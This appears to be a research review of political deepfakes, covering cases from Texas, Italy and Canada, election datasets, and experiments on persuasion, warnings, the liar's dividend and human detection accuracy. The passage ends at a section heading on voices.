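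The 85-second video is labeled "AI generated" in the lower right-hand corner, but Reuters describes the lettering as easy to miss. In *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the label "all but invisible" and demanded that the NRSC take the video down. Talarico's campaign accused its opponents of making deepfakes to mislead Texans.

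The NRSC published the video online, and press coverage then took it well beyond Texas. Pakistan's Express Tribune, for example, carried the Reuters story.

Texas has one of the strictest American laws on political deepfakes, and offenders face up to a year in jail. But the law applies only in the 30 days before an election, according to the television station KEYT, and only to state races, according to the news site Common Dreams. The NRSC's video met neither condition. No federal rule restricts the use of AI in political messages.

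The NRSC had already turned other Democrats' online quotations into fake video and audio. PolitiFact (2026) lists reports of AI-assisted advertising by a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts among the sources for its article on the Talarico advertisements. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, deepfake advertisements attacked both Thomas Massie and his rival, Ed Gallrein. A later advertisement against Talarico looked so artificial that Common Dreams thought it unlikely to fool most voters.

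### President Mattarella in ancient Rome

On 25 July 2026 Italian media reported on an AI-generated Instagram video showing Roberto Vannacci, a former general who leads the party Futuro Nazionale. Dagospia's *Non e' una saga, e' un delirio!* (2026), which reprints part of a la Repubblica article, describes Vannacci, dressed as a Roman commander, approaching a man on a throne who looks like Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella. The man hands him a parchment pardoning Mario Roggero, a jeweller convicted of killing two people after a robbery. Vannacci then frees Roggero from his handcuffs and leads him out of prison to a cheering crowd.

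The caption called for a pardon, and the video promoted a petition for one. It appeared on an account called Robertus Vannaccius, which Dagospia describes as close to Vannacci, and Vannacci shared it himself. The Repubblica article attributes the video to Vannacci, so either he or a supporter made it. The video showed a president on a Roman throne, so few viewers could have mistaken it for news footage, whether or not it had an AI label.

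Vannacci had caused an uproar a few days earlier with a video set in a Roman arena. According to il Giornale's *Vannacci gladiatore ordina l’esecuzione di Schlein e Conte* (2026), he orders the execution of the centre-left's leaders with a thumbs-down. One of them, Giuseppe Conte, said the video incited violence. Vannacci replied that his critics should take an antihistamine.

Elly Schlein, another of the politicians in the arena, then asked all parties not to use AI to attribute invented words or actions to opponents. Sky TG24's *Elezioni, patto Meloni-Schlein* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni agreed within hours. The Mattarella video appeared the day after their pact.

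The OECD's monitor classified the video as an AI incident under the title *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Misrepresents Italian President in Political Campaign*. The AI-written summary says the video shows Mattarella granting a pardon and risks misleading the public, but leaves out the Roman setting. It also says the video violates the pact, although Sky TG24 names only Meloni and Schlein as having agreed to it.

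The same monitor's OECD entry on the midterms describes the American campaign videos as deepfakes that deceive voters. It therefore describes a realistic imitation of a candidate and an obvious fantasy in almost the same way. IdentifAI's classifier could easily have made the same mistake if it worked from similar text.

Satire can do harm without deceiving anyone. Conte objected to the violence in the arena video, and his objection would apply even if every viewer knew the scene was fake. *Vannacci stregato dall'IA, la sfrutta pure per il programma* (2026), a column in il Giornale, takes a milder view and treats Vannacci's videos as the work of a comic performer who enjoys provoking the left. It says Vannacci made the arena video with Grok.

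### The fake photographs of Giorgia Meloni

On 5 May, Meloni published an AI-generated image of herself sitting on a bed in lingerie, one of several deepfakes of her then circulating online. She wrote that an opponent had passed the images off as real. She joked that whoever made this one had improved her appearance, then warned that deepfakes could hurt anyone and that many people, unlike her, could not defend themselves.

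Meloni blurred the name and profile picture of the person who had posted the image. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* (2026) identified the account from tips and the blurred picture. The account belonged to a Facebook user in Naples with 2,300 followers who often posts political and lifestyle content, including AI-generated material. The images later disappeared from the page.

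This identifies a person who shared the images, but that person may not have made them. The original audience may have been small, given the number of followers, but Meloni's response made the image international news. Politicians who want to expose a fake often have to show it to many more people.

Since 2025, Italian law has punished the illegal distribution of harmful AI-generated or manipulated content with one to five years in prison. Eurovision News Spotlight notes that people rarely make sexualised images of male leaders, so the harm falls mainly on women in politics. UN Women reported the same pattern among journalists, activists and other women in public life, and said the abuse affects their participation.

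Politicians also publish sexualised images of each other. Il Messaggero's *'Stop alle immagini truccate'. Appello ai partiti, no di Vannacci* reports that Vannacci posted a doctored photograph of a woman from the party Forza Italia, with a black bra in place of her white T-shirt. He rejected an appeal to the parties to stop using manipulated images. Vannacci has also published Roman fantasies, so the maker's identity alone is a poor guide to the kind of deepfake.

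### Canada's 2025 election

These three cases all became news. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examines what ordinary users post. The researchers collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the 28 April vote. They ran every image through a detector, then used AI models to judge the purpose of each suspected deepfake and the political leaning of the person who posted it.

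The detector flagged 11,005 images, or 5.86%, from six days in one country. That is more than the roughly 10,000 incidents IdentifAI recorded worldwide in over six years. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Livernoche and colleagues counted images rather than incidents and used "deepfake" for any AI-made picture. Many of the flagged non-political images were simple logo edits or overlays.

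In a test on 1,057 real and 163 fake images from the same platforms, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images and missed 22.1% of the fakes. If its error rates were the same on the full dataset, about 6.6% of the images were AI-made, slightly more than the share it flagged, and about 1,400 of the flagged images were real.

| Platform | Image posts | Flagged as deepfakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
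| X | 121,168 | 9,516 | 7.9% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 1,441 | 2.2% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 48 | 3.3% |

Right-leaning users appear to have posted deepfakes far more often than left-leaning ones. By the study's counts, deepfakes made up 9.24% of the images right-leaning users posted and 3.87% of those left-leaning users posted, although its abstract gives 8.66% and 4.42%. Much of this gap comes from where people post. On X, which had more deepfakes, the shares were 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left. On Bluesky, where left-leaning users far outnumbered right-leaning ones, the right's share was slightly lower than the left's.

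The researchers sorted the deepfakes by purpose into seven categories: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated, benign, hateful and non-political. "Benign" covered political memes, symbolic pictures and satire. Benign and non-political images together made up just under half of the deepfakes. That share is less certain because the researchers checked the political leanings of 200 users by hand but report no similar check of the purposes.

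Deepfakes received only 0.52% of all views on X, and the politically harmful ones received 0.12%. Since 7.9% of the image posts on X contained deepfakes, the average deepfake had about one-sixteenth as many views as the average other post.

Fabricated images, which imitate news photographs or other realistic scenes, were less common but had more views than any other category except the benign and non-political ones. They were thus the most viewed of the harmful kinds, and they are also the most likely to deceive. The study covers only still images, and both video generators and politics have changed since April 2025.

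### The 2024 American election

Fact-checkers and journalists see a different selection of deepfakes. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) started with 414 items from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, fact-checking organisations and news alerts. They kept only items that were still online, came from the main social media platforms and dated from May to December 2024. They counted copies of the same deepfake on several platforms once. This left 231 deepfakes: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

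Donald Trump appeared in 111 of the deepfakes, Kamala Harris in 79 and Elon Musk in 38. Republicans were the subject of 119, Democrats of 82 and both parties of 30. Postiglione and colleagues call these people targets, but the dataset records only who appears, not whether the maker wanted to hurt them. A flattering image of Trump made by a supporter would count as targeting him.

The same problem affects Cybernews's count of deepfakes of serving American officials, more than half of which show Trump. Moore points out in *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* that Trump likes to post such images of himself. The next most frequent subjects were Marco Rubio with 13 and JD Vance with 12.

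Postiglione and colleagues also tested whether deepfakes clustered around 21 key events, such as debates, party conventions and the attempts to assassinate Trump. Using a window of seven days on either side, they found that 70.4% of the days near deepfake activity were also near a key event, compared with 21.4% of other days. Every day near a spike in deepfakes was also near a key event.

This does not show a strong link, because almost any deepfake from that summer would have been near a key event. The events were so frequent that the windows cover all but four days between 20 June and 23 October.

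The link also depends heavily on a single week. Six days between 14 and 20 August account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes, including 50 on 18 August. The researchers conclude that deepfakes tend to appear three or four days before an event, largely because they date the start of the Democratic convention to 21 August, but it opened on 19 August, the day after the biggest spike.

The image generator that xAI had just added to Grok may have been a bigger cause than the convention, since it let X users make pictures of politicians within seconds. It would also help explain why Musk, who owns xAI, appears so often. The researchers found no significant increase before the presidential or vice-presidential debate. The dataset has no deepfakes from the week before election day that targeted only one party, more likely because the collection has gaps than because few were posted.

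These deepfakes had much larger audiences than the Canadian ones. Those published in the week before a key event averaged about 3.6 million views, and the others about 1.5 million, although the difference was not statistically significant. The audiences were probably larger than in Canada mainly because these deepfakes came from fact-checkers, who notice items that are already popular, whereas Livernoche and colleagues included posts that hardly anyone saw. IdentifAI's political incidents are probably skewed towards popular items too.

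### Influencers' faces and Canadian politics

Some political deepfakes don't show a politician. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, documents a network of 257 TikTok and 36 Instagram accounts that used the faces of real influencers. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million plays. By the end of that period, they were posting about 100 videos a day.

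The researchers found the network by searching for repeated formats, titles, captions and typing errors, and they traced videos back to the original footage. One account took 21 seconds of Ashley Hetherington, an American influencer, talking about dating. It looped the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, gave her an AI voice and redrew her mouth to match, so that she appeared to discuss Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. Her hair and eyes still closely matched the original footage.

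Most of the videos (84%) were about Canada, and the country's trade war with the United States accounted for 71% of the views. The most popular was an invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, which had 5.1 million views. None of the videos disclosed the use of AI, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 4% of those made from real influencers' footage.

The political commentator Cole Bennett learned from followers that some of the videos used his face, according to *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026). Bennett had been posting about the Alberta referendum at the time. His followers knew him well enough to be suspicious, but someone who had never seen him would have had less reason to doubt the videos.

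The makers remain unknown. Steel concludes they were almost certainly outside North America, because the accounts were least active when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. These are the only clues to a particular country, and they don't show that a government was involved.

Their purpose is also unclear. The network had no visible way of making money, though it could have been building an audience to use or sell later. Its messages were inconsistent. The influencer Andrei Jikh appeared, in videos that used the same clip of him, to say both that Canada's economy was collapsing and that the country was building a future beyond the United States. The operators seem more likely to have been trying whatever attracts viewers than promoting one policy, but people who simply wanted to divide Canadians might also post contradictory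 messages.

A tracker that looks for fakes of politicians would miss this network entirely.

### Who the makers are

Campaigns are the easiest makers to identify because they often publish under their own names, as the NRSC did in Texas. Vannacci also shared his videos openly, though it is less clear whether he or his supporters made them.

Individual supporters probably make a large share of political deepfakes, but the evidence is indirect. In Canada, most accounts that shared many deepfakes had modest followings. *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of AI images in pro-independence posts on X rose 3.5-fold from January 2025, before the province's referendum on independence. Many of those images will have been illustrations rather than deepfakes, and someone who posts an image may have copied it from elsewhere.

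Investigators have linked some deepfakes to foreign states. Indicator reports that Russian information operations have impersonated Western politicians and media, including Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris. But foreign operators do not necessarily work for a state. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the BBC traced anti-immigration AI videos about Britain to people running dozens of connected accounts from overseas.

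Some people make deepfakes just for money. Scammers do, but political content can also be profitable. Steel mentions a network of 340 Facebook pages that earned money from AI-generated fake news aimed at Canadians.

Many other networks remain anonymous. In *Slopaganda* (2026), Ross, Steel and colleagues examined 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession and had nearly 40 million views. The presenters, a mixture of AI avatars and paid American actors, posed as Albertans but often mispronounced words and misunderstood local politics. The researchers could not establish the channels' origin or purpose. In the United States, The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who praised Trump, according to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026). Many of the accounts have since vanished, which makes them harder to trace.

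| Case | Evidence about the maker |
|---|---|
| Talarico advertisement | The NRSC published it under its own name |
| Mattarella video | Vannacci or a supporter |
| Meloni photographs | One person who shared them is known, but the maker is not |
| Impersonation of Bournazel | Attributed to a Russian operation |
| Anti-immigration videos about Britain | Traced to operators overseas |
| 293 accounts with influencers' faces | Unknown, almost certainly outside North America |
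| 20 channels on Alberta's secession | Unknown |

The maker is unknown in three of these seven cases. Journalists and researchers chose the cases, so this proportion can't be used as an estimate for political deepfakes in general. The Canadian and American election datasets don't provide a better estimate because they don't record who made each item.

Counting videos instead of cases would make the share much higher, because the network with the influencers' faces posted thousands of them. Public discussion can therefore easily overstate the role of campaigns, whose deepfakes are the easiest to attribute.

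## Do political deepfakes change beliefs or votes?

A count of political deepfakes doesn't show how many people they influenced. For a deepfake to lose a candidate votes in the most obvious way, voters have to see it, believe it, think less of the candidate because of it, and still feel that way when they vote. Researchers have measured exposure on a few platforms and run many experiments on belief and attitudes, but their evidence on the last step is mostly what people say about how they would vote.

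Most experiments show the fake to everyone in a group, but in a real campaign, many voters never see one. Livernoche and colleagues found that deepfakes received about half a percent of all views on X around Canada's 2025 election. These experiments therefore estimate the effect on people who see the fake, which can be far larger than the average effect on the electorate.

### Does video deceive more than text or audio?

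Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested an assumption behind early warnings about deepfakes, that people would believe a video more readily than a written claim. They presented invented scandals to a representative sample of Americans as video, audio or text. The videos were no more convincing than the other formats, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* puts the share of people convinced at 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. The videos also worsened opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, about as much as an ordinary attack advertisement would.

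Another early concern was that campaigns would aim deepfakes at the people most likely to react. Dobber tested this in *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* with a fake video of a Dutch politician. Targeting strengthened the effect, but for a much smaller group than expected.

More recent experiments have also found no consistent advantage for video. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Murphy, Ching and colleagues asked a first-year student to make the best political deepfakes he could with easily available tools. They then showed 443 people in Ireland true news stories and one invented scandal about either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

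Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of those who read the scandal as text said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video from a paid service. The apparent advantage for deepfakes is uncertain because the groups were small. With two politicians and at least three formats, no more than about 74 people on average saw each version. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

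The effect on voting intentions was just as uneven. According to Hedrih, the paid-for video reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio version by 31%, but the researchers' own summary gives a maximum of 20%. The fakes of McDonald didn't change voting intentions, so the Harris result can't be used as a general estimate of a deepfake's effect.

Visual fakes don't always need AI. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans false claims about the missing airliner MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine, presented as text, AI-generated still images, or real videos with a false context. Visual material had no general advantage over text. Only real video in a false context stood out, and only for the claims about Ukraine.

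### Damage without belief

A deepfake can harm a politician even if viewers don't believe it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) showed this with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seeming to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

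*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) found that participants in both countries considered the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the two politicians after watching them. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had little room to think worse of them. Participants' general political views did not change. The Pelosi video, for example, did not make Americans more sympathetic to the rioters.

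The researchers questioned participants three times over about a week, and by the end the damage to the politicians' reputations had mostly faded. Among American participants, seeing a video a second time increased the damage but did not make the video more believable. Fact-checks further lowered belief in the fakes but did not undo the damage.

A fake with such short-lived effects would matter most in the last days of a campaign. But the experiment dates from 2021, and its videos had visible glitches, imitated voices and wildly uncharacteristic statements. A subtler fake might convince more people and have longer-lasting effects.

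Other work also suggests that a politician's supporters are more vulnerable to this kind of harm than opponents. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants watched videos of Joe Biden labelled as real or fake and later tried to remember which statements came from real videos and which from deepfakes. They generally did well, but those who approved of Biden were worse at remembering that a statement came from a deepfake.

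Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of deepfakes that can do harm without making a false political claim. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports lower ratings on all three measures in its title. A politician in Meloni's position may therefore lose support as well as privacy.

### When viewers know the video is fake

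The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official called John Carter appears to be secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. The three versions were a real video with an actor, a deepfake with a different face, and a control in which slot machine noise drowns out the confession.

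Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, those who saw the deepfake after a warning that it was fake averaged 0.87, while those who saw the control version averaged −0.40. The difference is 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

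The second experiment, with 275 people, compared a specific warning that "this video" was a deepfake with a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.29 | – | – |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating over the control by 2.43 points when viewers got no warning and by 0.91 points when they got the specific warning. The warning reduced the effect by a little over 60%, though these figures are approximate because the groups had 34 to 48 people.

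A third experiment replaced Carter with a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, and used newer AI software to make the fake. Of the 50 people warned about the fake, 56% still believed, because of the video, that she was guilty, compared with 87.5% of those who weren't warned.

Some participants may have ignored the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said the video was or might be a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. Those who answered only "maybe" had some reason to take the confession into account, because they thought it might be real.

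Another possible explanation is that some participants treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Carter exists only in the experiment, and people rarely think a film character is innocent just because the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this explanation. Voters usually know something about a real politician, which gives them other evidence to weigh against a fake.

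Participants also seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the third experiment, 30 people recognised the deepfake they had been warned about as fake. Of these, 24 pointed to something in the video, and only six mentioned the warning. Warnings may therefore become less effective as generators improve and visible faults disappear.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) used a fake witness who accuses someone else of a crime. Attacking the witness's credibility did not make the deepfake warning more effective.

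### Do warnings lower trust in real footage?

Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning contained no information about the video that followed, but it reduced the real confession's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 without making participants more likely to call the video a deepfake. Participants seem to have become more cautious about video evidence in general, and the researchers advise against general warnings for this reason. The warning reduced the rating for the fake by about twice as much, but the experiment was too small to establish that it works better on fakes.

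Specific warnings had less consistent effects when they were false. When the researchers told people that the real Carter video was a deepfake, the share who thought he was guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. The same false label made little difference to the influencer's real confession, which 79% of people believed with the label and 83% believed without it.

The doubt created by a false accusation can also last. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic political speech along with a claim that it was false. Among the 788 who took part in both rounds, the speech was still less credible three days later, but their policy preferences had not changed.

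Deepfakes themselves may have a similar effect on trust. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people different edits of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. In the full video, the screen splits halfway through to reveal the actor Jordan Peele providing the voice, as Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* explains. Versions without this reveal left many viewers unsure whether the video was true but did not convince them that it was. The unsure viewers had less trust in news on social media, but their uncertainty may not have caused this. The researchers randomly assigned only which video people saw, and people who already distrusted the news may have been more likely to feel unsure.

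In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, a third of the participants identified a true story as fake. The cause is also unclear here, because the researchers had just asked whether any of the stories were false, which would make most people suspicious.

### The liar's dividend

If people doubt real recordings, a politician can benefit from dismissing a true scandal as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

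Participants watched a video or read a transcript about one of four real scandals, in which politicians no longer in office had made offensive remarks. Some were then shown an invented statement in which the politician said the story was false, while others were shown no response. In one version of the statement, the politician emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, much as the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad once dismissed a human rights report by saying "You can forge anything these days". In another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

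Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
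| Opponents are behind the story | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

False denials clearly helped politicians when the reports were written. In the first study, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a false denial. The denials worked on independents and supporters of the other party, though blaming opponents worked best within the politician's own party. In one study, the denials also reduced the share who believed the politician had made the remarks from 44% to about 35%. Earlier studies, which used a vaguer question, found no such change.

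False denials worked much less well against video. They succeeded only in November 2022, just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. People were also more familiar with deepfakes by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% between the two studies. If familiarity was the cause, false denials of video should be more effective now, but these studies can't settle that. They also did not test audio on its own, which matters for a secretly recorded phone call.

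Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. Politicians in the video group claimed that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text group only denied a written story. The denial is easier to accept because it doesn't require believing that someone forged evidence.

It is also uncertain how much of the dividend depends on AI. In another of the experiments, with 2,996 people, alleging misinformation won slightly more support than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations. But an ordinary denial did almost as well, and the difference between the two denials was not statistically significant. Politicians may have been getting much of this benefit from denials long before deepfakes existed.

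The experiments probably overstate the benefit of a denial in one respect, because participants read it immediately after the scandal. In real life, journalists may challenge the denial, and in the one study that tested a fact-check, the fact-check removed the small gain. But an active politician can repeat a denial for weeks with help from allies and friendly media.

Doubt can also spread without a politician's help, as the rumours about Netanyahu's death showed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* attributes similar reactions in Sudan mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's side and reject evidence that doesn't. Nearly all the experiments took place in wealthy democracies, so they may underestimate the problem in a country at war, where people have few trusted sources.

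### Could a deepfake decide an election?

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. Kapoor and Narayanan, who analysed 78 election deepfakes, think the danger is exaggerated, because cheap fakes are far more common and work just as well. A cheap fake is misleading material that needs no AI, such as an old video with a false caption. The experiments comparing video with text and audio support this view, as does the finding that a deepfake hurts a candidate about as much as an attack advertisement.

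A collection of cases can show which techniques people use, but not how many votes each one changes. Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, point out that researchers know much less about the effects of cheap fakes than about those of deepfakes. The claim that the two are equally effective is plausible but needs more direct tests.

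Those who are more worried can reply that an effect on votes would be very hard to detect. The number of votes a fake changes depends on four things:

**votes changed = voters × share who see the fake × share of viewers who change their vote × share whose change lasts until they vote**

Suppose that 20% of 5 million voters see a fake, 2% of them change their minds, and the change lasts until election day for a quarter of those. The fake then changes 5,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. If those votes all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 10,000 votes. That could decide a very close race, but a poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would not reliably detect it. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take hundreds of thousands of respondents.

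The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that deepfakes have no effect on votes, but better evidence against very large effects, which would be easier to notice. Most fakes probably don't change who wins, because few races are as close as the one in the invented example and few fakes reach a fifth of the electorate.

Another reply is that the software has improved since the research was done. Hameleers and colleagues published their experiment on Pelosi and Buma in 2026 but ran it in 2021, and even Clark and Lewandowsky's last experiment dates from September 2024. None of these studies used the video generators that became available in 2025.

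But better pictures can make a deepfake only as convincing as a real video. Clark and Lewandowsky's fakes were already close to that limit. Without a warning, participants rated Carter's guilt at 2.14 after the deepfake and 2.18 after the real confession. Fakes of well-known politicians probably have more room to improve, because viewers can compare them with what they know of the person's voice and opinions. The higher rate of false memories for Murphy and colleagues' paid-for video suggests that quality can still matter. Cheaper software also lets people make many more fakes, and an experiment with a single video can't measure the effect of that.

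The most common reply is that lost trust is a harm in itself, even if no votes change. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change a candidate's popularity. Some of the best experiments don't fit that summary. Pelosi and Buma became less popular, at least for a few days, and Schiff and colleagues found that a single false claim of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response.

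Only 23–33% of the comparison groups said they trusted the media, so trust could not fall much further. A gradual decline over years of seeing fakes would not show up in an experiment lasting a few minutes. It would also be difficult to attribute to deepfakes alone, because many other things affect trust in the news.

### The 2026 midterms

Voters in the American midterms in November saw far more AI-made political material than participants in the experiments had. Spending on AI-generated advertisements had passed $137 million by mid-October, according to Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Many viewers may have recognised the scenes as artificial, but the experiment with Pelosi and Buma suggests that recognising them would not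 fully protect the candidates.

Before the midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) gave a gloomy view of the danger to them, although it also noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reported experts' concern that voters would start to doubt what was real.

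Early assessments deal more with how people used AI than with its effect on election results. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University. In survey data presented there, election officials worried mainly about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust. The survey data covered officials' concerns, not AI's measured effect on voters. The meeting took place a few days before the vote, so the participants could not have assessed the outcome.

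*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, also from November, examines posts by candidates themselves and finds that they are using more AI and often don't disclose it. To estimate the effect on votes, researchers would need a comparison group. A campaign could provide one by running an AI-generated advertisement in randomly chosen districts and a conventional one with the same message in others, then comparing the official results.

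## Can people tell deepfakes from real recordings?

In most recent experiments, people tell deepfakes from real recordings better than chance but get 25% to 40% of the items wrong. Results depend so heavily on the software that made the fakes that no single percentage describes human ability. The two surveys behind the headline that "most people can't spot them" did not measure that ability.

### What the surveys asked

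Two German public bodies surveyed more than 3,000 internet users for the Cybersecurity Monitor 2026. According to heise online's *AI fraud*, 47% believed they could recognise AI-generated content, but a third had never used any of the common ways of checking it. Only 28% had looked for visual errors such as faulty shadows or deformed limbs, and 19% had checked whether the source was reliable.

These answers don't support Biometric Update's conclusion that people fail to recognise deepfakes, or heise online's headline that Germans overestimate their ability to do so. A person can notice that a video looks wrong without ever having inspected a shadow, or inspect every picture and still be bad at spotting fakes. Three in ten respondents had never knowingly come across AI-generated content, so many of those who had never checked anything may have seen no reason to.

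Self-assessments also vary from survey to survey. In one by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026), only 34% trusted themselves to recognise deepfakes.

The other survey, which Forrester Consulting ran in July 2025 for Experian's *Building Trust in a World of Deception* (2026), covered 979 senior fraud managers at companies. Of these, 58% said they struggled to identify whether an attack had involved generative AI. Such attacks include scam emails written by a chatbot as well as fake faces and voices, and a manager who investigates a fraud afterwards may have no recording to examine. This is evidence that companies can't count AI fraud reliably, but it doesn't show how well their staff recognise a fake. Experian sells fraud prevention, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

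### How a detection test works

In a detection test, the hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items they call fake. If half the items are fake, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of real items people call real.

These five invented people took such a test:

| Person | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
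| Calls everything real | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Calls everything fake | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Trusting | 40% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Suspicious | 85% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Skilled | 85% | 15% | 85% |

In a test where half the recordings are fake, someone who calls everything real scores 50% without catching a single fake. Someone who calls everything fake gets the same score but makes the opposite mistake. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one answer response bias.

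A hit rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. People who can't tell the difference will call fakes "fake" exactly as often as they call real items "fake", whether that is 50% of the time or 20%. Many researchers use a measure that separates ability from response bias:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell real from fake, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy for someone who doesn't favor answering "real" or "fake".

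### Results up to 2024

*As good as chance* (2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Accuracy averaged 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The uncertainty range for the overall figure, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes 50%, so the researchers described performance as at chance level.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, but concluded that people do better than chance. The two reviews differ mainly on whether the evidence rules out pure guessing. Accuracy also varied widely among the studies behind each average. In earlier video experiments reviewed in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it ranged from 58% to 89%.

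Most of this research used older fakes, so the averages are a poor guide to what people can do now.

### Faces

Some newer fakes are easier to recognise than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on portraits from five image generators. Each person saw portraits from one generator, mixed with real photographs from Flickr. Before any training, participants' average accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator that many earlier studies used. It was about 78% for GPT-5 and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

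Untrained people noticed that the newer generators' portraits tended to look too perfect. StyleGAN2's mistakes were smaller and more local, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged into the skin.

A GPT-5 image made to deceive may still be hard to catch. Guo and colleagues used the generators' portraits as they came, without retouching. Someone who wants to deceive can ask for an ordinary-looking snapshot, make 50 versions and publish the best one.

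### Voices

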